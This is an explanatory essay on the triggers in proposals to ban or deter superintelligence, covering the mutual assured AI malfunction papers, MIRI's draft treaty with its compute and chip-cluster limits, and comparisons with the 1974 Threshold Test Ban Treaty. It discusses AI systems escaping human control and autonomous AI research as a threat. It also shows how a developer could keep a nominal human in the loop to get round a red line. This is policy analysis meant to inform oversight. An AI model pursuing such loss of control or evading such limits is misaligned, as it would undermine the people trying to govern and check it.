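# Triggers proposed in plans to deter or prohibit superintelligence

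## What a trigger is and how to test one

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies openly aim to build it, and since 2025 researchers, campaigners and legislators have published plans to stop them. Some plans rely on the threat of sabotage by rival states, others on a treaty or a plain ban. All need a trigger, which is the event, activity or measured quantity at which the ban applies or others may act.

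By September 2026, proposals to ban superintelligence had reached the legislatures of Britain and the United States. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which the government does not support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back the bill and pursue an international agreement. In the United States, a new bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the legislation in both countries with a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

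Sobel's bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Development is harder to identify than deployment, because a company developing superintelligence looks, for most of that time, like one working on its next product. Somebody has to decide at what point ordinary product work becomes prohibited development, and has to be able to tell when a company has reached that point, even though they may be watching from another country.

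### Training runs, FLOP and chips

Present-day AI systems are neural networks, and what they do depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the long computation that sets these parameters. The software repeatedly tries the network on data or tasks, measures how far off it was, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it took. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

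The arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors that do this kind of sum very fast and a great many at a time. One of them, NVIDIA's H100, has become a yardstick. It performs about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, and any set of chips that matches this speed counts as one H100-equivalent. FLOP therefore measure the work in a run, H100-equivalents measure the speed of the machinery, and time connects them:

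FLOP in a run = H100-equivalents × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × share of full speed achieved × seconds

A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents working at half speed would need about 94 days for a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and a cluster of 10,000 would need a little over nine. Limiting the size of clusters is therefore different from limiting the size of runs, because a developer with fewer chips can train for longer.

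Chips could be a useful basis for a trigger because they are physical objects, expensive and hard to make. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat chips like enriched uranium, and report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computation behind a model and its scores on standard tests. Better algorithms also raise those scores, but they are not physical objects that a satellite could photograph.

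### Why act before the project succeeds

Hendrycks and colleagues address their argument to rival states. If a country racing towards superintelligence loses control of the result, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly, a position so strong that every other state survives only if that country allows it. Rival governments have a motive to interfere in either case, so they don't need to know which will happen. The United States reasoned similarly in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb.

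On this view, the matter is urgent because AI systems may come to do AI research by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. They call the resulting process, in which AIs design their own successors, an intelligence recursion. They point out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

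Scher and colleagues worry instead that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and they argue that a ten per cent chance of human extinction would be reason enough to wait. They also argue for stopping before a dangerous model exists, because until then a government only has to police training. Afterwards it must also police inference, the everyday running of the finished model, which requires far more invasive controls. Developers cannot reliably predict the scale at which dangerous abilities will appear, so the limit has to be set well below the scale where they might.

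Both arguments assume that superintelligence could be built fairly soon and would be as powerful as its name suggests. Readers who doubt this will see less need for a trigger. Scher and colleagues note, however, that a halt would also help with unemployment and misuse, so it might attract people who do not share their main fear.

### Four bodies of writing

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the first of the papers on mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They describe MAIM as a form of deterrence in which every major power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and they think the world is already close to it.

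The draft treaties would have governments agree on a halt in advance. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published the full text of one in November 2025. Under its terms, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and bans some kinds of research.

The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold. The institute, another nonprofit, released it in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon as another early signatory. Tens of thousands of other people have since signed it.

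Finally, scenario forecasts are stories about how AI development might go, with dates for the events. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Forecasters need not propose any rule, but they have to decide what would make a president or a politburo act, so their stories also contain triggers.

### The parts of a prohibition

A *prohibition trigger* is a line that a state (or, in the AI plans, a developer) may not cross. Arms-control negotiators set one in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to carry out any underground nuclear weapon test with a yield above 150 kilotons, starting on 31 March 1976. That limit is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control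 and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

A *response trigger* is the finding that permits others to act on it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped tests at 150 kilotons, but its response triggers were set at other levels. Ifft, the former deputy head of the American delegation, explains in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that even the testers could not predict their own yields precisely. The two sides therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would be a subject for consultation and would not count as violations. Other response triggers were far below the cap, so a state could receive foreign inspectors for a legal test. Under the verification protocol that entered into force with the treaty in 1990, a planned yield above 35 kilotons gave the other side a right to on-site inspection, and one above 50 kilotons gave it a right to measure the explosion with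 its own instruments.

The *response* was mild. The parties would consult, ask questions and supply information. As a last resort, either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty contains no sanctions and no right to use force. The AI plans go much further, and the possible responses in *Superintelligence Strategy* extend to physical attacks on data centres.

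The *lifting condition* is whatever must be true before the prohibition ends. The test ban treaty ran for five years and renewed for five more each time, unless one party gave notice or the two replaced it with an agreement to end all testing. The Future of Life Institute asks for conditions that are much harder to establish: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A permanent ban, like the one in the American bill, has no lifting condition.

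The test-ban negotiators also had to deal with intent. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to dig, put out oil-well fires and study the earth's crust, and a device that excavates a canal can also teach its makers something about weapons. The negotiators could not determine the purpose of each explosion, so according to Ifft they had each side declare its weapon test sites. Any nuclear explosion inside a declared site counted as a weapon test, and one anywhere else counted as peaceful and fell under a separate treaty with its own limits.

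Scher and colleagues do much the same for AI. Their draft defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is stricter and stranger than the usual definition, and an inspector could not safely test for it. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is aiming at superintelligence. This replaces the developer's purpose, which nobody can measure, with a fact that can be measured. Most of the triggers in the AI plans are proxies of this sort, and the quality of the proxy matters more than the wording of the ban.

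### Deterrence, by denial and by punishment

Deterrence is for states that have not signed a treaty or might cheat on one. It works by attaching a penalty to an action so that the other side decides against it. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, April 2025) sets out the logic. The deterring state announces a red line and makes a threat, which is a credible commitment to impose a penalty if the other state crosses the line. A red line in this sense is both a prohibition trigger and a response trigger, and a gap between the two, like the one the test-ban negotiators allowed themselves, would weaken it.

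A deterrent threat can take two forms. In deterrence by denial, the threat is that the action will fail. The standard example is arming an ally so that an invasion would stall. In deterrence by punishment, the threat is to leave the aggressor worse off even if the action succeeds, as with economic sanctions after a military attack. In AI, wrecking a training run would be denial, while attacking a rival's power grid or disrupting its trade in response would be punishment. Strategists generally consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, provided it can stop the action.

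Denial needs an early trigger because it has to happen before the project finishes. Punishment can in principle come later. But if the finished project would give its owner the kind of monopoly that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear, a state that waits until afterwards may no longer be able to punish anyone, so threats to punish the development of superintelligence also need early notice.

### Seven conditions, and two more questions

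Drawing on earlier work such as Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, Abecassis reduces successful deterrence to a checklist:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. So is its will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
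7. The other side responds, at least to a sufficient degree, to costs and benefits.

Capability, will, cost and responsiveness depend on who is threatening whom, so an analyst would have to judge them separately for every pair of states. The conditions about the red line concern the trigger itself. They apply equally to a treaty or a domestic ban, where nobody is threatening sabotage, and they form the core of the test in the sections that follow. Abecassis also gives these conditions the most weight, and finds that the main fault in MAIM is its lack of clear and monitorable red lines.

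Each condition is harder to meet than it looks. A line can fail the first because there is a way round it, such as a method of building the forbidden system that never produces the forbidden measurement. It can also fail through "salami slicing", in which the other side advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. Whether a trigger can be monitored depends on who is monitoring it. A developer can read its own logs and an inspector can visit a building, but a foreign government without inspection rights has only its spies and its national technical means (satellites, intercepted signals and other remote sensing), so it may miss a crossing that the developer and the inspector can easily see. The other side also has to know in advance what will count as crossing. Governments sometimes prefer to leave this vague, as the United States does over Taiwan with its policy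 of "strategic ambiguity", though even there both sides would recognise the implicit line, which is the start of a large-scale attack.

Two further questions complete the test. They are additions made for this comparison and do not come from Abecassis's checklist.

One test of a trigger is how much warning time it gives a government between detecting that someone has crossed the line and the outcome it wants to prevent. If the outcome follows the crossing by a period L, and detection takes a period D, the warning time is L − D. That is enough only if it exceeds the time the government needs to decide and act. Three weeks may be enough for a cyberattack already prepared, but not for a round of sanctions.

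The other is how often the trigger would fire on harmless activity. False alarms arise when the line is drawn so that it includes harmless projects, or when faulty measurement puts a harmless project on the wrong side of a sensible line. If dangerous projects are rare, even an accurate monitoring method can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose there are a thousand harmless projects for each dangerous one, and the method never misses the dangerous one but wrongly flags one harmless project in a hundred. It will raise about ten false alarms for every true one. That may be tolerable if the response is a visit from an inspector, but not if it is a missile.

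A government that wants more warning can set the trigger earlier, but more of the activity it catches will then be innocent.

### The test ban under the five questions

Whether anyone could commit the unwanted act without exceeding the 150-kiloton cap depends on what that act was. If the aim was to end very large underground explosions, no one could, because any such explosion would exceed the cap. The cap was also a real constraint. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests from 1972 to 1976 with reported yields above it. But in the preamble the two governments also spoke of ending the nuclear arms race, and by that standard the cap fails, because both could keep developing new warheads with smaller tests. A trigger can therefore be tested only if the plan is clear about its aim.

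Seismometers thousands of kilometres away could easily detect a large test, but they measured its size much less reliably. To turn the signal into a yield, analysts had to make assumptions about the type of rock, its water content and the path the waves had taken. In the 1980s the uncertainty was commonly quoted as a factor of two, so an estimate of 150 kilotons was compatible with anything from 75 to 300. In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site using a cable in a nearby hole. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and the shock wave's speed gives the yield. Both sides were satisfied with the results, but the method requires the consent of the state under suspicion.

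The cap does well on clarity because it is a single number in a unit that physicists on both sides used every day. The only ambiguity came from the understanding about slight breaches, since "slight" has no exact value.

In the formula above, D is the time until a government has a finding it can act on, which may come long after an instrument reading. Ifft gives the arms controllers' standard as the ability to detect significant cheating in time to take corrective action. Seismic monitors could detect an explosion within minutes, and a state needs much longer than that to turn one oversized test into a deployed weapon. But British and American seismologists argued for years over how to determine whether an explosion had exceeded 150 kilotons.

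The 150-kiloton cap did worst on false alarms. The hard rock under the Soviet test site transmits seismic energy well, while the softer rock of Nevada absorbs more of it. American analysts who did not fully correct for this overestimated the size of Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the neglected geology for "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating". Measurement error also caused false alarms, because if a country tests right at the limit, about half of the estimates will come out above it by chance. By the late 1980s, around ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates over the cap, but so did about as many American tests when analysts applied the same methods to them. Accusations still reached the newspapers, and scientists could not refute them because the data were consistent with yields both above and below the cap. Writing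 long after the Soviet Union collapsed, Ifft still did not know whether it had ever exceeded the cap, or how often the United States had done so by accident.

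## The triggers in the writings on mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, attaches no number to any of its triggers, whereas the test-ban negotiators had a single number to argue over. The paper also does not list its triggers in one place. Its most general statement is that a state should expect to lose its AI project once any rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk. The trigger is therefore the rival's belief, which the developer cannot check. Other passages are more specific, but readers have to infer several of the triggers.

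### Eight candidates

| Trigger | Status in *Superintelligence Strategy* | What a rival government would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A bid for strategic monopoly | Explicit | What the developer intends, or how much power the finished system would give it |
| A high risk of losing control | Explicit | How well another country's safety methods would work |
| A large disadvantage in AI capability | Explicit | How good the best systems are on both sides |
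| A government-run superintelligence project | Implicit | That the project exists, and what it is for |
| Fortified data centres | Implicit | That a hardened site will house AI |
| Refusal of inspection | Implicit | Whether the rival has let inspectors in |
| Three "critical capabilities" | Implicit | What an unreleased model can do |
| An intelligence recursion | Implicit, but explicit in later writings | That AIs are doing the research without people |

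A bid for strategic monopoly is the trigger closest to the danger MAIM is meant to prevent, but it is very hard to use because it depends on what a developer wants, or on how much power a system that does not yet exist would give its owner. Governments can't solve this problem by relying on what developers announce. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the main reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that most of the leading AI companies are already planning for AI systems that build their own successors. If announced ambition were enough, the trigger would have been met some time ago. Yet when David Abecassis of MIRI asked in April 2025 why no one was already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, the only exception he noted was export controls.

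A government-run project would be easier to identify. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence partly because China could watch the site by satellite and would not wait for the project to succeed. But companies build today's leading systems, so a trigger based on a government project would miss them.

The disadvantage in capability is a more defensible trigger. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest, since China had lately stayed only about six months behind the United States. A defender of the paper they criticize replied beneath their article that the gap between countries is what endangers a state, not the absolute level either has reached. Two governments could at least try to measure a gap. But this trigger would not stop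 two countries from racing side by side to superintelligence, because no gap would open to give either cause to act, and both may lose control of what they build. A gap can also open without any act by the leading country, because the country behind has had a bad year. And Russia, whose AI industry is weak, could say that the trigger has already been met.

Fortified data centres are among the easiest triggers on the list to detect. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival would have years to notice the construction and object. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their own defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. This trigger protects the threat of sabotage,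 which works only on targets that a saboteur can reach. It does not cover a superintelligence project in an ordinary building above ground, and an army that buries a command computer might set it off even if it has no interest in superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors also worry that rumours of hardening could be enough to cause alarm.

The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. It recommends basing policy in general on these rather than on "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it describes as too vague a term for making decisions. The paper does not say that a state should attack a rival over any of these capabilities, and it gives a good reason why a state might not. It rejects a voluntary moratorium triggered by hazardous abilities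 such as hacking, because armed forces want those abilities. A state with its own AI hackers would find it awkward to cite a rival's as grounds for sabotage. The paper treats virology mainly as a terrorism risk, and its remedy is to keep the model away from terrorists.

Capabilities also make poor boundaries because they tend to emerge together. Abecassis observes that a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. He adds that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Of the three capabilities in the appendix, only autonomous AI research is specific to the danger that MAIM addresses, and a state that uses this capability at scale is running an intelligence recursion.

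### The recursion as a red line

Later writings have settled on the recursion as the trigger. In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave as an example red line a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja count only "fully autonomous" research as a recursion, which excludes today's practice of people doing the research with AI help. A recursion is the only kind of AI development that they name as a red line. The fleet was 10,000 AIs in the original illustration, "thousands" in the post and "huge" in the reply, so its size is evidently not a threshold. The trigger depends mostly on whether the research is fully automated.

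The original fleet, at 100 times human pace, would do a million researcher-years of work in a year. Progress would speed up far less than that, because experiments use up chips and take time however many researchers are waiting for the results. But even the tenfold speed-up with which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make their point would change the balance between two countries quickly. Suppose that the leader starts G months ahead and begins to progress *s* times as fast as before, while its rival carries on at the old pace. After *t* months the lead, counted in months of ordinary progress, is

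lead = G + (*s* − 1) × *t*

If one side starts six months ahead and its progress then speeds up tenfold, its lead grows to 15 months after one month and to 114 months, or nine and a half years, after twelve. The recursion therefore matters even to people who care only about the gap, because it can widen a gap that both sides have come to accept into one that somebody might fight over.

Similar arithmetic shows how a developer could get round the line. Suppose a research cycle used to take 100 days. People still do a tenth of the work, such as approving experiments, at their usual speed, while AIs do the rest 100 times faster. The cycle now takes 10 days for the human part and 0.9 of a day for the AI part, so it runs about nine times as fast as before. The project gets nearly all of the tenfold speed-up in the paper's example without becoming fully autonomous. Real research does not divide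 so neatly, but a developer required to keep a person in the loop would have good reason to look for the arrangement that wasted the least time.

A broader definition would close this loophole, for instance by counting any project in which AIs do most of the research. But it would also cover much ordinary AI development, and the deterring state would have to specify how much automation it would tolerate.

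### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses on a ladder. From lowest to highest, the rungs are spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and wider hostilities, which might include threats to things unconnected with AI. The labelled thresholds between the rungs mark changes in the attacker's conduct, such as the point at which sabotage becomes open or physical. A reader could easily mistake these thresholds for triggers, but no rung corresponds to any particular finding about the rival's AI.

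Under the text's rule for escalation, a state moves up a rung when the one below has failed. Open cyberattacks follow if covert methods prove too limiting, and some leaders may contemplate physical attacks if the cyberattacks falter. This order is sensible, but it allows the response to a faint suspicion to start on the same rung, and go as far, as the response to a confirmed recursion. Under the test-ban protocol, by contrast, a larger planned explosion gave the other side stronger rights, first to inspect and then to measure. A comparable schedule for AI might let a rumour of a recursion justify only spying and questions until there was better evidence. The text urges the AI powers to clarify the ladder with one another, which would be the occasion to agree on such a schedule, but it does not propose one.

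Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the ladder also serves as a warning. If talks have failed to establish where the line is, they write, the rival will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has crossed one. Similarly, Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

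This conflicts with the reasons for preferring covert sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours it because it leaves few signs, since training runs are unpredictable enough for a developer to blame bad luck. But an attack cannot serve as a warning if the victim mistakes it for a bug. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that MAIM does not depend on the victim's knowing who was responsible. They are right about deterrence by denial, since a project that will probably fail is a poor investment whoever sabotages it. To learn of a particular red line, however, the developer has to recognise the sabotage as a deliberate message and work out which of its many recent activities prompted it. Abecassis has watched strategy exercises in which the American and Chinese players covertly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed somewhat but neither stopped, though he acknowledges that this is a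 limited sample.

### Gradual progress and late warning

AI research is unlikely to become autonomous on a particular day. Abecassis expects each new generation of models to speed researchers up a little more than the last, so a rival would never see a single step that justified an attack. Wildeford and Delaney ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. Delaney considers even recursive self-improvement, the trigger usually proposed, "quite fuzzy and continuous", and adds that a developer could also expand its computing capacity and training runs in small steps.

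Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would plainly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves. That may be so, and a government does not need to know exactly when a rival crosses the line if it can tell later that the rival is well past it. But the government must then still have enough time to act once the case is clear.

The two sides disagree about how fast a recursion would run. Abecassis thinks that waiting for someone to deploy automated researchers means waiting until the last possible moment, and that the recursion might then run too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Jason Ross Arnold raises the same worry in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff", which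 would take minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would be plenty of time to disrupt the recursion.

By the formula, how soon the lead becomes intolerable depends heavily on the speed-up. If a rival would find a five-year lead intolerable, and the leader starts six months ahead, a tenfold speed-up produces that lead in six months and a hundredfold speed-up in about 17 days. Both figures assume a constant speed, but in a recursion each generation of AIs is supposed to work faster than the one before.

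The interval L, also months to years, includes the detection time D, which the rival has to subtract to find how long it has to respond. Arnold's example of late detection is DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Their surprise suggests that American intelligence had given them little warning of what a well-known Chinese company was about to publish. The response takes time as well. According to Abecassis, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit, and an AI developer can return to a saved copy of its model after an attack. If each act of sabotage only delays the developer, the deterring state needs enough time for several.

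So Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to the objection that a recursion must be too fast for any response. A government that expects a slow takeoff could reasonably rely on their red line. They have not shown that months would be enough time to respond, though, and they seem to recognize this, because they add a fallback. If the recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, they write, the inspection arrangements that MAIM encourages could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins, but they do not specify any.

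One argument for drawing the line late comes from an exchange with RAND, an American research organisation. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that a threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, since a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is wrecked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat can apply to especially risky methods such as the recursion, which leaves the rival free to develop AI in other ways. This is one of their better replies, because a state that can keep most of its programme by avoiding one activity has something to lose by crossing the line. Unfortunately, a trigger narrow enough to leave the rival that much freedom also lets it assemble the chips, models and staff that a recursion needs, which shortens the warning.

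### What a rival can see

In Arnold's example of a false alarm under MAIM, American analysts learn that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence. Washington activates its sabotage plans, when in fact Beijing was preparing a national cloud-computing service. In his example of the opposite error, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design. He thinks MAIM relies too heavily on what he calls the big three observables (chips, data centres and computing power) and that new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data may matter as much. Development is also spread over many laboratories and sites, so there is a great deal to watch. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to release false information that understates its progress, and spying to check on a rival's work looks much like spying to steal it.

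Arnold's deeper fear is that each side will reason about the other's suspicions: if they think we are close to superintelligence, they will attack, so we had better attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had already warned of something similar in their work for RAND, and Mazarr repeats the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, in part because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected each side to study the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and thought the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

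Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. In their view, a frightened government with poor intelligence might attack even without such a doctrine. This is a fair reply to critics who suppose that the danger would disappear if everybody rejected MAIM, but it does not help in choosing a trigger. If analysts cannot distinguish a recursion from a busy data centre, a doctrine of preventive sabotage gives their government another reason to act on bad information, unless the doctrine also improves the information.

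*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spies alone. Abecassis finds this circular. The threat has to be a response to some red line, but a state cannot see whether its rival has crossed that line without inspections, and it gets inspections only if the threat has already worked. The only way out he sees is to threaten things not clearly connected with dangerous AI, and he doubts that states would give in to what amounts to blackmail.

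Another option is to make the refusal of transparency itself the trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they write that a rival which hardens its projects and ignores demands for transparency, even after some escalation, would confirm its belligerent intentions. Refusal would be a useful trigger because it is public, both sides know when it has happened, and it can happen years before a recursion. But a state may refuse because it keeps ordinary military or commercial secrets in the same buildings, so false alarms could be frequent. They would be tolerable if the response were a sanction or a protest, but every step above spying on the MAIM ladder is an attack or a threat of one.

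Hendrycks and Khoja also have a simpler answer to the charge of circularity. They say security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, so capable states can start by spying and agree on verification later. This breaks the circle for as long as security stays lax. It works better for China than for the United States, since Arnold judges Chinese laboratories much harder to infiltrate, although they reveal some of their secrets by publishing models. It also makes deterrence depend on poor security at AI companies. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want AI developers to reach the highest level of cybersecurity.

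### Does deterrence need a precise line?

In their most ambitious reply, Hendrycks and Khoja dispute the assumption made so far that a red line ought to be clear. They regard precise red lines as one tool for shaping a rival's sense of risk, alongside deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but have never specified how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words like "reasonable" and still work. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI" is too vague to shape a rival's expectations effectively.

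Delaney gives another example in their favor. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and Russia is probably more careful as a result. A state that doesn't know where the line is may keep its distance, whereas a precise line would encourage it to go right up to the edge.

The thresholds in these examples are vague, but both governments can see roughly how close the intruder has come to crossing them. Everyone knows when the power fails in a large city, and both air forces can follow a jet on radar when it enters Estonian airspace. Automated AI research also has a vague threshold, but the activity itself is hidden. The legal comparison fails for a similar reason. A court applies "reasonable" after the event, with evidence from both parties, and earlier judgments narrow the meaning of the word. A government considering sabotage has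 to decide beforehand, mostly on secret evidence, and is itself a party to the dispute.

Cyber deterrence has also been selective: it may have prevented an attack on the whole power grid, but Delaney notes that lesser cyberattacks have become a normal part of relations between states. Such attacks are tolerable for a power grid because a hundred small intrusions need not cause a blackout, but the same number of small advances in automated research may well add up to a recursion.

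The example creates another problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review's version of this American threat as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If vague threats of nuclear retaliation keep foreign hackers from attacking American power stations, they should also make them hesitate to attack American data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. Their critics could drop the demand for precision without weakening their case much, because the more serious problem is that a rival may be unable to tell how far the developer has progressed. Agreed measurements would help with that, and Hendrycks and Khoja call for verification and for detailed talks in which states keep explaining how they would respond to specific developments. States would have to use those talks to set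 the triggers that the MAIM papers leave unspecified.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker in several respects, including the reliability of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, since a state would disrupt a threatening project before any attack took place. They liken it to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the complaint about retaliation but makes the complaint about red lines more pressing, because a missile launch is much easier to recognise than a research project that may become dangerous next year.

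Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which he defines as a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The lack of clear red lines is one of several reasons the second figure isn't higher. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and multiplying them treats the steps as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back.

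### Plans without a trigger, and a case for earlier ones

Some of MAIM's critics would rather make a trigger unnecessary. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give anyone complete dominance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure harder to damage. He concedes that his argument would change if there were one profound threshold.

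In another RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience, and they want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. Neither plan makes any of MAIM's triggers more precise.

Mazarr also reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not see a moment of decisive disadvantage coming. They see the competition as gradual, and consider putting AI to use as important as having the best model. Delaney adds that doubt that the current kind of language model will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If so, the Chinese government might see a recursion begin without recognising it as a reason to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think this unlikely, and assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI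 as American ones.

A mismatch between the two governments' strategies could also be dangerous in the other direction. Mazarr's version of resilience includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure. To a government that had adopted MAIM, these measures would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. If Washington followed Mazarr while Beijing followed Hendrycks, American precautions would set off one of the few triggers in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a satellite might detect.

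Abecassis sees the same weaknesses but would keep the threat and move the red lines much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders would then have something physical to watch and time to act. He accepts that these earlier lines would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

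## Limits on training compute and chip clusters in draft treaties

Abecassis, Scher and two others wrote MIRI's draft agreement, which sets such earlier limits and gives the numbers that the MAIM papers lack. The draft would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no approval. For post-training, the further training a model receives after the long first run that gives it its general abilities, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP. Any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, which the draft calls a covered chip cluster, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

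The drafters describe these numbers as best guesses but have kept them. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats all four. The version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings that July leaves out the treaty text, which was in an appendix, but gives the same limits for training and clusters.

### What the limits would stop

A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out new models of a kind that companies have already built. The drafters place the limit slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI also notes that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. A new model at the limit would therefore be trained with less than a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

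Existing models would stay legal to run. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of them had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers have published the parameters of many, which no treaty could recall. The post-training limit exists mainly for these existing models. Scher and colleagues count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so its owner could adapt it but not substantially rebuild it. The limit would have constrained recent work. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the drafters' rounded figures of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1 suggest that this step alone took well over 10²³ FLOP.

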